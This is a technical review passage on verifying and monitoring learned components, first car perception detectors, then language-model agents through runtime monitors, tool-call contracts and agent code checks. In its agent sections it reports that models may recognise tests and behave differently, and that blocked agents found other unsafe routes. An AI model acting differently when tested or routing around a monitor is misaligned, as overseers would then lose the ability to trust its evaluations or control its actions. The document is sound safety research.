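The tool saves the most effort where a proof makes tests unnecessary. The car in the example takes the median of three distance readings. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. If two of the three readings are within the permitted error, the median is too. So if the car in front is wide enough and the weather is clear, a proof shows that the perception system is accurate, however bad the camera is.

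The tool draws random scenes and counts those that meet the two conditions as successes without simulating them. If 6,000 of 10,000 scenes meet the conditions and the other 4,000 pass their simulations, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%. Without a proof, 4,000 passing simulations would give a limit of about 0.075%.

In both of their case studies, braking and a drone, Vin and colleagues got a stronger guarantee than they got from testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. The braking proofs took significant time to write by hand. An AI coding tool wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, which is safe because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof.

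The "camera" in the braking example takes the true distance and adds a little random noise, so the example does not yet show that the approach works for a real learned detector. The guarantee also covers only the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### Learning intervals for a monitor

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) uses the intervals to monitor a system while it runs, whereas the work described so far uses them in proofs beforehand. The monitor receives only sensor readings, from which it must estimate the risk of a violation within a set number of steps, for example when an aeroplane is about to land and vehicles are moving near the runway.

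The underlying model is an interval hidden Markov model, in which the system moves between states as in an interval Markov chain, but the monitor receives only observations that depend on the state. Suppose the system moves from its start to a safe state with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or to an unsafe one with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and both states produce the same sensor readings. After that step, the monitor reports a risk of 0.3, the highest the intervals allow. Skurka and colleagues prove that a program can decide in polynomial time whether this highest risk exceeds a given threshold.

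They learn the intervals from simulated runs in which the true states are visible. Each bound starts close to 0 or 1 and counts as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations, called its strength. If a state then occurs *N* times and a particular step follows *k* times, a bound *I* with strength *n* becomes

(*n* × *I* + *k*) / (*n* + *N*).

For example, an interval from 0.01 to 0.99 with strength 10 becomes 0.271 to 0.369 after the step has followed in 27 of 90 cases. If the new data conflict with the old interval, the method uses a lower strength, which gives the new data more weight.

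The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, but this theorem gives no confidence level for a finite amount of data. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 27 out of 90 is about 0.21 to 0.41, twice as wide as the learned one. This ratio grows with more data, because the learned interval shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations, while sampling error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The monitor is certain to be cautious only if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, and the learning rule doesn't ensure that.

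To use data efficiently, the method tests the current monitor on sample sequences of readings and computes the lowest and highest risk for each. When these are far apart, it collects more runs that resemble that sequence. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states.

The monitors did well on the smaller problems. For a landing problem with 1,170 states, the table compares them with an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities. Even the ideal monitor misses many dangers because the rates are averages over all possible alarm thresholds, and it hardly ever raises an alarm at the highest ones.

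| Monitor | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 |
| interval model | 0.713 | 0.174 |
| regression on the readings | 0.748 | 0.165 |
| conformal prediction | 0.383 | 0.503 |

Conformal prediction, used here to statistically correct a neural network's risk estimates, missed far fewer dangers but raised three times as many false alarms. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to its design for systems without random motion.

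They also compared the intervals with point estimates. In a problem with two moving robots, a model with point estimates understated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the interval model almost never did. Most of the understatements were small. But in a problem built to contain very rare situations, the point-estimate model rated some highly dangerous sequences as low-risk, because the data contained too few examples to estimate the probabilities accurately. The interval model still had wide intervals there and overstated the risk.

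The extra caution adds computing time. On another robot problem, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for point estimates. Learning on the largest problem, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours. On the next largest, with 10,760 states, every method produced estimates far from the ideal ones.

Skurka and colleagues also hid some of the system's variables from the learner, so that several real states became one state in the model. In a version of snakes and ladders with this change, the interval monitor understated the risk for a significant number of sequences, though for fewer than the point-estimate monitor. The convergence theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the model to have the same states as the system.

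## What about learned components does not fit a finite set of states?

A finite specification can describe a component with infinitely many states. Each component state only has to correspond to a specification state and stay within its bounds. For a learned detector, one specification state, such as "obstacle 20 to 25 metres ahead", covers an enormous number of images, every sequence of frames that could precede them, and whichever version of the network is running. The bounds are correct only if they hold in all these cases.

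### More inputs than anyone can list

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) puts the number of possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power 1,800,000, a number with over four million digits.

Dividing the inputs into regions gives a finite model, with wider intervals and more unknown verdicts. An exact analysis of the network would avoid this loss, but no algorithm can provide one for every system that runs without a time limit. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that the problem is undecidable for a network that repeatedly observes a system and acts on it. No program can correctly determine in every case whether the system can ever get from a given set of starting states to a given set of target states, such as crashes.

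The proof uses simple programs with two counters, whose instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide which of these programs eventually stop. Schilling and Zimmermann turn any such program into a network whose three inputs are the current line number and the two counters. The network's three outputs are the same quantities after one more instruction, and the surroundings only feed the outputs back in as the next inputs. The system therefore reaches the program's last line exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide which programs stop.

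These networks need only six hidden layers, or one if they may have more inputs and outputs. The difficulty therefore comes from the endless repetition rather than from deep networks or complicated environments. For some kinds of environments, including the motion in simple models of cruise control, a program can search step by step and will eventually find any reachable target, but the search may never end if the target is unreachable.

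*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) had already proved a similar result by storing a computer's memory in the decimal digits of two numbers. Both proofs need exact arithmetic, with counters that grow without limit or numbers with unlimited digits, neither of which a real controller has. Three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible combinations, so the question is decidable in principle for a real controller, but nobody could check them all. The theorems also don't rule out proofs about particular systems, so a model made of regions can still show that one given car never crashes.

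The question becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed. Akintunde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a system stays safe for *k* steps is coNP-complete, the same complexity class as checking a single pass through the network. For a larger language of time-limited requirements, which can also express that some sequence of events is possible, the problem is PSPACE-hard and can be solved in nondeterministic exponential time.

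In one of their tests, an agent crosses a frozen lake of three by three tiles with two holes, and may slip to either side of the direction it chooses. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The faster method proved in 1.2 seconds that the agent avoids the holes for six steps, but needed 111 seconds for ten. The time roughly tripled with each step because each step has three possible outcomes, and at that rate 20 steps would take about two and a half months. (For this particular lake there is a much easier way. It has only nine positions, so an engineer could run the network on each of them and check the resulting model for all time.)

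The second test, on advice to pilots, does have continuous states. The time needed depended on how close the aircraft was to danger. For an aircraft initially descending at 37.5 feet per second, one method reached an answer for ten steps in under three seconds. At 40 feet per second it took 29 minutes, and at 43.5 it exceeded the one-hour limit. These results cover only three possible accelerations for each piece of advice, although the pilot could choose any value in a range.

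### Errors that come in runs

A Markov model gives each state one set of probabilities, whatever happened earlier. A camera detector may have no memory, but successive frames show almost the same scene. If low sun hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably hide the pedestrian in the next.

Suppose two detectors each miss an obstacle in 10% of frames. The first detector's misses are independent, so it misses three frames in a row with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. The second misses obstacles only when fog blinds it, which happens throughout one approach in ten, so its probability is 10%. A table of single-frame error rates is the same for both detectors, although the second is a hundred times more likely to miss three frames in a row.

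Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore argue that engineers should treat errors as a time series. In their simulations the detector switches at random between seeing a vehicle and missing it, and they set the overall miss rate and the average length of a gap separately. A detector that misses a vehicle for 0.1 seconds in every second has the same 10% miss rate as one that misses it for two seconds in every 20. At 15 metres per second, one of the speeds they use, a car travels 1.5 metres during the short gap and 30 metres during the long one.

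*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses a case in which the number of misses decides whether a car crashes. The car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, and a detector checks ten laser scans a second for that vehicle. A tracker keeps a record of the vehicle until the detector has missed it in nine scans in a row. After about five more scans without braking, the car can no longer stop in time. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses, and the approach lasts at most 55 scans.

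In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames, with an upper confidence limit of 6.7%. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is at most about 1 in 87,000. But Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not independent for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses such a vehicle once will probably keep missing it.

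A few such vehicles are enough to invalidate the result. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is never recognised by the detector. This adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, far less than the 1.5 points the calculation allows for sampling error. But it raises the probability of a dangerous approach to at least 1 in 1,000.

### When a varying probability covers a common cause

An interval model can cover some correlated errors if the probability may take a new value within its interval at every step. The true probability of a miss in the next frame must stay inside the interval after every possible history. The probability of three misses in a row is the probability of the first, times the probability of a second after one miss, times the probability of a third after two. If none of these is above the interval's upper bound *u*, their product is at most *u*³, however the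 errors are related.

Suppose that, depending on the light, the detector misses 5% of frames on half of all approaches and 15% on the other half. The average miss rate is 10%, and the probability of three misses in a row is 0.175%. An interval from 5% to 15% gives an upper bound of 0.34% on that probability, which is correct and not too loose.

An interval estimated from pooled frames usually fails the condition, because it reflects uncertainty about the average rate. When fog blinds the detector for a whole approach, the probability of another miss after the first is close to 100%, far outside an interval such as 8% to 12%. More data of the same kind makes this worse, because it narrows the interval around the average.

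The table compares four descriptions of a detector that never misses except when fog blinds it, which happens on one approach in ten. The correct answer is 10%.

| Description | Highest probability of three misses in a row |
|---|---|
| independent misses at exactly 10% | 0.1% |
| any probability from 8% to 12% at each step | 0.17% |
| any probability from 0% to 100% at each step | 100% |
| one probability for the first frame, one after a miss, one after a detection | 10% |

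The third description is safe but useless. The fourth gets the right answer because its state includes whether the detector missed the previous frame.

### Putting the past into the state

One frame of history may not be enough for real detectors. The last nine frames have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of hits and misses, and each distance bin would need an interval for every pattern. A model that counts only the current run of misses, up to nine, needs ten states per bin. But long runs are rare, so the log contains little evidence about them. If the log has three runs of eight misses and all three continued to a ninth, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a ninth miss runs from 29% to 100%.

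The state can also record the cause of the errors instead of their history. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this with separate models for bright and dark scenes. Salay and colleagues propose different formulas for different causes. Errors due to rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, while errors due to a vehicle's poorly reflecting surface may persist throughout the approach. The state can record only causes that somebody has thought of and can identify in the data.

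Dividing a continuous state into regions can create a dependence on history that the original system did not have. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a point that moves around a circle by between 90 and 108 degrees at each step. The point's next position depends only on its current one. In a version of this example, we divide the circle into a first arc from 0 to 140 degrees and a second from 140 to 360. A point that has just entered the second arc is at 248 degrees at most, so its next step takes it no further than 356 and it can't leave. A point that was already in the second arc one step earlier may be able to leave. The probability of leaving the second arc therefore depends on the previous arc as well as the current one.

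An interval that covers every position in the second arc is valid, but it runs from 0 to 1, so it allows the point to go from the first arc to the second and straight back, which is impossible. Banse and colleagues instead make each state a sequence of recent regions. With 20 regions and sequences of three, the model can have up to 8,000 states. They also bound the difference between the model's distribution and the real one, and report that longer memory reduces the error in some cases. Their proof assumes that the system settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts, which is not true of a car that ends up either safely stopped or crashed.

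Regions therefore cause two problems. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* widens its intervals to allow for different distances within a bin, but this does not account for dependence on earlier frames.

With a language model, the history is the conversation so far. The refund assistant may be in the state Open with a customer who has just arrived, or with one who claimed 20 messages ago to be the shop's manager. The same interval for paying an unchecked refund in Open has to be valid for both customers. Giving every possible conversation its own state would solve this in principle, but almost every conversation in the log would then be the only example of its state.

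### Retraining, updates and new surroundings

Every bound estimated from data applies to one version of a component in one set of conditions. Seshia and colleagues point out that if a system keeps learning, verification must either allow for its future changes or continue while the system runs.

Developers often retrain even components that do not learn in use. Salay and colleagues organise their safety argument so that most of it still holds for a new version of the detector. The dangerous situations, the 14 misses and the frequency of crowded scenes stay the same. Only the miss rates for single frames need measuring again, and developers can reuse the old test frames for this. But if they trained the new version on the test frames that the old one missed, its results on those frames will look better than its performance on the road.

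A silent update is harder to deal with because the engineer does not know that the old bounds no longer hold. Suppose the supplier of the refund assistant replaces the model behind the same interface. The shop could send the assistant a fixed set of 300 test requests every day, but this would detect only large changes. If the update raises the rate of improper refunds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, each day's test has a 74% chance of finding no improper refunds. Comparing the answers word for word doesn't help much, because a model that samples its words at random gives different answers even without an update. A contract that fixes the version or requires notice of changes gives better protection, but the shop must then trust the supplier to comply.

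Tests are also less useful if a model can recognise them, because it may then behave differently in ordinary use, where the intervals were supposed to apply.

A new environment can invalidate the bounds even if the component stays the same. The conformance check in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* can estimate whether the old intervals still fit, but it requires a sample of runs from the new environment, so someone has to operate or simulate the system there first. The result covers only the conditions that the sample represents.

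### Concepts without a formula

No formula defines which pictures contain a pedestrian. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) asks how anyone would specify a car. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry thought it might even be impossible to formally define tasks that amount to a version of the Turing test.

In practice, labelled data replace the definition. People mark the pedestrians in a set of pictures, and a miss is a marked pedestrian that the detector fails to find. The miss rate then depends on how the labellers decide hard cases, such as a person in a wheelchair, a shop-window dummy or a face on a poster.

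Whether an object counts as detected also depends on how closely the detector's box must match the box in the label. Benchmarks measure this by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. According to Piazzoni and colleagues, one benchmark requires a score of at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. If the detector's box is the right size but shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, the score is 0.6, which counts as a detection for a pedestrian but a miss for a car.

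Another approach is to specify properties that don't require a definition of the concept. Seshia lists several, including robustness (small changes to the input do not change the answer), invariance (a rotated picture gets the same label) and monotonicity (raising a particular input never lowers the output). Tools can check these formal properties. But a detector that gives the same answer to every picture has all three, so they can't replace the requirement to find pedestrians.

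### Specifying only the system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry concluded that a learned component may not need a formal specification if the requirement is stated for the whole system. For example, checking that a car keeps its distance doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. This approach also ignores errors that don't matter. Piazzoni and colleagues ask how much it matters that a car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian if it still brakes.

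Dreossi and colleagues turn this idea into a method for finding failures in automatic braking:

1. Analyse the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and again with one that is always wrong. The situations in which only the first car is safe are the ones where the classifier makes a difference.
2. Search the pictures that belong to those situations for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
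3. Simulate the whole system to find out whether each mistake leads to a collision. If none does, narrow the set of situations and repeat.

In discussing the results, Seshia describes two pictures that the network misclassified, one of no concern and the other a real hazard. The method searches for failures, so finding none does not prove that the system is safe. Dreossi and colleagues say that nobody can expect such a proof for the systems they consider, some of which contain black boxes. Step 2 also needs pictures whose correct labels are easy to work out.

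The main argument for component bounds is that engineers need them to combine evidence. Salay and colleagues quote two sample claims from an earlier guide to safety arguments. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The guide does not explain how the second claim affects the first.

Their own method connects the two levels by multiplying three upper bounds for each dangerous situation: how often the situation arises, how likely the detector is to make a dangerous series of errors in it, and how likely those errors are to cause a crash. The method counts only errors that matter to the system, such as missing the vehicle ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same scenario and thresholds, and treats a miss as hazardous only if the missed car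 is inside a region of interest.

For the stopped vehicle, the bound on a dangerous series of misses was about 1 in 10,000 approaches, including crowded scenes. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that there is a stopped vehicle at every junction, that junctions are 500 metres apart, and that every such series causes a crash. Under these assumptions the bound allows one crash every 5,000 kilometres, which is far too many for a real car. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the bound, although they make up at most 4.3% of all scenes. The detector's measured miss rate in crowded scenes was 4.5%, no worse than in other scenes, but the test set contained only 67 crowded frames with a vehicle ahead, so the upper confidence limit on that rate was 11%. Labelling more crowded frames would probably lower the bound considerably without changing the detector.

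This would be harder to find by testing the whole system. To show with 95% confidence, by driving alone, that at most 1 approach in 10,000 ends in a crash, an engineer needs about 30,000 approaches without a crash, and has to repeat them after each change to the detector or the brakes. The calculation from components used about 1,500 labelled frames. Most of this saving depends on the assumption that misses are independent, so the engineer still has to test that assumption on whole approaches.

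The two positions are closer than they appear. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry accept that a specification of the component's interface is useful for testing, and suggest that an approximate one, inferred from observed behaviour, could be enough. Salay and colleagues work back from a crash to the 14 misses. Both approaches still need labels, because someone must mark the vehicle ahead in every test frame before those misses can be counted.

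## How far do these specifications work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its replies, for example by searching a database, editing a file or paying a refund. Each action is a tool call. Most specifications for agents use tool calls as steps and the status of the task as the state. Neither the model's weights nor the conversation would be a useful state, because the weights stay the same throughout a run and almost every conversation is unique. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of tool calls, each paired with the state just before it.

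Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define the state of a session more fully, as the events so far, a set of stored facts such as the caller's identity, and counters such as the number of tokens used. Every tool call, tool result, model input or model output moves the session to a new state. The history can grow without limit, so their monitor reduces each action to the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this a refund?" and "Is the amount at most 50?". An automaton stores only as much about past answers as the rule requires.

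The refund assistant's states Idle, Open and Checked work the same way, since they record the status of a request and leave out the conversation. Xiao and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because, they argue, it affects the outside world only through tool calls. But an assistant can also do harm with words, for instance by promising a refund that the shop doesn't owe. A monitor of this kind can test whether a reply matches a pattern, but not whether it is true.

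### Checking the next few words

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a method that uses text as the state. It starts from a fixed opening, such as "The player won because". Each possible continuation is a state, and each step adds one token with the probability that the model gives it. There are too many tokens to follow them all, so the tool keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold or it has kept a maximum number of tokens. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state, where exploration stops.

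For that opening, Mistral-7B had a 0.0365 probability of producing male-leaning text within five tokens, and a 0.0030 probability of producing female-leaning text. The threshold was 0.8, with a maximum of 15 tokens per step. The model for the first result had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check.

The figure of 0.0365 is a lower bound because the tool counts everything in the terminal state as not leaning male. If the tool keeps exactly 80% of the probability at each of five steps, it examines 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total, so the true probability could be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.71. The unexamined share is larger where the 15-token limit applies first.

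A second run that counted the terminal state as male would give an upper bound. The two results would form an interval with no sampling error, because the probabilities come directly from the model. The upper bound matters most to someone who wants to show that a model avoids some kind of text. Gross and colleagues suggest that a result of zero verifies the absence of bias in the bounded process, but that result does not cover the continuations that the process leaves out.

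### A language model as a policy in a known environment

A second paper, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), treats the language model as a policy without memory. The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process that the engineer already has. The tool prompts the model with a description of the current state, receives an action, and adds the states that action can lead to. It repeats this until no new states appear, and a model checker then computes the exact probability of failure.

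One environment is a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid. The agent has to reach a goal in the opposite corner without falling into a hole, but it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the five language models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The language models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

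The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had zero probability of falling in. However, its chain had only four states, and even the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares, so its policy could never reach the goal. It satisfied the safety requirement in the same way as the lift that never moves.

Each result is exact, but only for one random seed. A language model normally samples its answers, but the test fixes the seed so the same prompt always gets the same action. In a taxi environment, the probability of running out of fuel was 1 for three models and 0 for the other two. With another seed, the same model might choose different actions and get the opposite result.

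If a model samples its actions at random, the engineer needs an interval for the probability of each action in each state. For example, if the model chose to refuel in 28 of 30 independent queries, the 95% confidence interval would be about 78% to 99%. An interval Markov chain could then combine these intervals with the known environment.

### Chains learned from recorded runs

If nobody has a model of the environment, an engineer can record the agent at work and count how often it takes each step. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), an expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and a step is a move from one state to another. The method estimates the probability of each step from the recorded runs. It usually adds one to the count of every physically possible step,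 so that a step missing from the data doesn't get probability zero. During a run, a monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

They tested this on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stops the agent if safety falls below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
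| stops the agent if safety falls below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| warns the agent if safety falls below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by about a fifth. The monitor is useful, but it relies on point estimates of probabilities. In the paper's stove example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 cases, so the model uses a probability of 16.85%. If the cases are independent, the 95% interval is about 12% to 23%.

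Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tests would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to bound the error at 0.1 with 95% confidence. They had 30, and say they were testing usefulness, not certifying the models. With an error of up to 0.1, an estimate of 0.92 doesn't show that the agent meets a threshold of 0.9. In a separate test on conventional driving software, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms on safe runs, but a threshold of 0.5 produced false alarms on 75% of them. They also warn that no amount of data corrects for states that leave out relevant history.

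*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) addresses both problems. Its method, TraceToChain, automatically groups similar steps into states, adds two end states for success and failure, and gives each estimated probability a 95% interval. For one agent design, the chance that a retry led directly to success was 3.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. Each interval covers only one probability, so an engineer who needs all the intervals to be right at once still has to widen them, as with the bins of a detector.

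The method also tests whether a Markov chain fits the runs. One test compares how long successful runs took with the chain's prediction. The other checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. In 15 artificial data sets where the next state did depend on the last two, the first test rejected none of the chains and the second rejected all 15. A chain can therefore predict the length of successful runs well even when the agent's next state depends on more than its current one.

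The fitted chains predicted the probability of success within a given number of steps with an error of at most 0.053 on held-out runs from seven artificial agents. Those runs came from controlled simulations, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves raw runs from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

The paper also proves that hidden shared conditions raise the chance that several attempts in a row all succeed, just as fog raises the chance that a detector misses several frames in a row.

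| Method | State | Source of the probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| bounded text | the text so far | the model's token probabilities | one number, where the cut-off calls for an interval |
| policy without memory | situation in a known environment | the environment model | one number, valid for one seed |
| ProbGuard | a combination of chosen facts | counts from recorded runs | one number, where sampling error calls for an interval |
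| TraceToChain | a group of similar steps | counts from recorded runs | an estimate with an interval and a test of fit |

### The code around the model

The program that calls the model can also limit what the agent does, whatever the model's probabilities are. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examined how well programs do this in 40 popular open-source agents. It covers 496 places where the agents' code calls a language model and uses its reply. Of the models' outputs, 48% could determine what the program did next or run as code, and 73% of those never reached a person.

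Code can't show which checks are missing, so the researchers needed an independent standard. An AI agent described what each call was for, without copying the existing checks. A second agent, which never saw the code, used this description to list the constraints that the call should satisfy. A third listed the constraints in the code, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments to check the process.

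The expected constraints include, for example, that the model chooses a tool the program actually offered, that a verdict is one of the permitted answers, and that a generated command is safe to run. Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of constraint:

- A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model that the program never verifies.
- A code-checked constraint makes the program reject or repair a reply that breaks it.
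- A capability-bound constraint removes the means to break it, for instance by never giving the model access to a tool.

Only code-checked or capability-bound constraints remove steps from what the agent may do. If the shop only writes "never refund an unchecked order" in the prompt, the agent can still make the refund, so an accurate specification must list it as a may-transition. Of the constraints that programs placed in the request to the model, 67% were prompt-only, like this one.

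Checks were present both before and after the call at 82% of the call sites, but 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of the sites, or about 26, satisfied their whole contract. One coding agent, CodeWhale, ran a reply as Python code whenever the reply contained a certain kind of code block. It checked that there was code to run but not that anyone had approved it, and it had no sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code), although its documentation described one.

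The 5.3% figure depends on how strict the expected contracts were, and language models wrote those contracts. The run-time tests are firmer evidence. Weng and colleagues identified 60 ways missing constraints could help an attack, and triggered 38 of them. A small code change that enforced the expected constraint stopped all 38.

Such checks can block a bad reply but can't make the model produce a good one. They therefore set upper bounds on behaviour (what the model may do), but the lower bounds (what it must do) still have to come from tests.

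### Verdicts on an unfinished run

The system that Xiao and colleagues built, ContrAgent, checks tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts. In one of their examples, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. The tool translates each contract into automata, which give one of three verdicts while the session is still running:

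- **Idle** means that the assumption has failed and nothing that happens later can repair it.
- **Fail** means that the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair, while the assumption has not failed beyond repair.
- **Active** covers every other case.

Suppose the contract has no assumptions and guarantees that every request eventually gets a reply. After a request, the verdict is Active, because a reply may still come. If the session ends without a reply, the final verdict is Fail. The guarantee about refunds is a safety property, so it can fail mid-session. The monitor blocks a call that would change the verdict to Fail or Idle.

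The three-valued verdicts on specifications concern all the components that conform to a specification, whereas ContrAgent's verdicts concern all the ways one run could continue. Fail corresponds roughly to false. Active is similar to unknown, but it also includes runs in which the agent has already done everything the guarantee requires. Idle means the contract holds only because its assumption failed, so it is no evidence of good behaviour. No verdict confirms that the agent has met its guarantee until the session ends, when Active does.

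A running verdict of Fail can also become a final verdict of Idle, because Xiao and colleagues define the final verdict as Idle whenever the assumption fails at any point in the session. If the assistant pays too large a refund and the policy service supplies invalid data ten steps later, a check of the complete recording returns Idle. They prove that the running and final verdicts agree on safety guarantees, but only if the assumption holds throughout. Reviewers should therefore also look for the first Fail among the running verdicts.

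ContrAgent reaches its verdicts without a language model, so it always gives the same run the same verdict. But someone still has to write the rules correctly. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that agents complete their tasks. In one study in the survey, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding needs replication, as the survey notes, but it is still a good reason to specify what an agent must achieve as well as what it may do.

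### When the grader cannot decide

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, November 2026) proposes written behaviour contracts for agents in businesses. A contract lists what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must abstain for lack of evidence. If the order database times out, for example, the contract requires a refund assistant to say what is missing or pass the case to a person, because a timeout doesn't show that the order doesn't exist.

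Unlike in a modal transition system, "must" here means that the agent has to perform the action whenever the rule applies.

After a run, code checks and a language-model grader return Pass, Fail or Indeterminate. Indeterminate means that a grader couldn't reach a conclusion. It differs from ContrAgent's Active because the run is over, and from an unknown verdict on a specification because the agent has already either followed the rule or broken it.

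For rules about safety and abstention, Song counts indeterminate runs as failures. This is cautious because it gives a lower bound on the share of recorded runs that passed. For rules about quality, the method leaves indeterminate runs out of the total and reports them separately. If 76 runs pass, 4 fail and 20 are indeterminate, the reported rate is 76 out of 80, or 95%. The true rate could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, and readers need the separate count to work out that range.

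The sample contract requires the agent to pass all *k* repeated trials of each safety rule. When *k* is small, an agent that meets this requirement can still have a substantial failure rate. After 20 independent trials with no failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate extends to about 17%. Song offers no proofs or benchmark results, and neither case study is a controlled experiment.

### The case for contracts in layers

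Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (May 2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single safety check is enough for a deployed agent. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Before the robot moves, one layer checks its plan against the instructions and the home's policies. Once sensor data are available, a second layer checks that the robot is approved for its surroundings. While the robot moves, a third layer controls its speed and force.

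Each layer needs information that doesn't exist earlier. For example, nobody can tell from the plan alone that a medical procedure will close room 15, or that a resident will step into the corridor. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that each layer needs its own contract with its own probability, and that each layer's guarantee should serve as the next layer's assumption.

The argument shows that some checks must wait for later information, but it gives weaker support for the claim that an agent needs three separate layers. In the paper's terms, one component that made all the checks at the right times would count as three layers with hidden boundaries, so the conclusion is partly true by definition. The third layer also concerns physical motion, which the refund assistant doesn't have.

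Not every rule needs a probability. If the program blocks any refund that lacks a record of a check, the rule against unchecked refunds holds however the model behaves, as long as the code and the record are correct. Probabilities are needed for things that code can't decide, such as whether the agent understood the customer. Bensalem and colleagues accept that yes-or-no guarantees are preferable where they are achievable, but argue that a whole system of this kind can't have them.

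### Testing the rules for combining layers

In the paper's numerical example, the three layers hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and the robot is safe only if all three hold. The simplest rule, the union bound, adds the failure probabilities to get 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the robot is safe with probability at least 0.77.

The second rule is meant to improve on this by using the probability that two layers fail together, which is 0.02 for each of the three pairs. It adds all three probabilities back to get 0.83, which the paper presents as a lower bound. But the exact value in the same table, which also uses a probability of 0.004 that all three layers fail together, is 0.826, so 0.83 is too high to be a lower bound.

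The error comes from runs in which all three layers fail. The rule subtracts such a run three times, once for each layer, then adds it back three times, once for each pair, so it counts the run as safe. The result is an upper bound, and it is exact if the three layers never fail together.

Adding back only two of the pairs fixes this, because no unsafe run then counts as safe, even one in which all three layers fail. The result is 0.77 + 0.04 = 0.81. Based on the pairwise figures, the true value therefore lies between 0.81 and 0.83.

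| Rule | Result | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| subtract the three failure probabilities from 1 | 0.77 | a valid lower bound |
| also add back two pairs | 0.81 | a valid lower bound (not in the paper) |
| also add back all three pairs | 0.83 | an upper bound, which the paper calls a lower one |
| also subtract the triple failure | 0.826 | the exact value |
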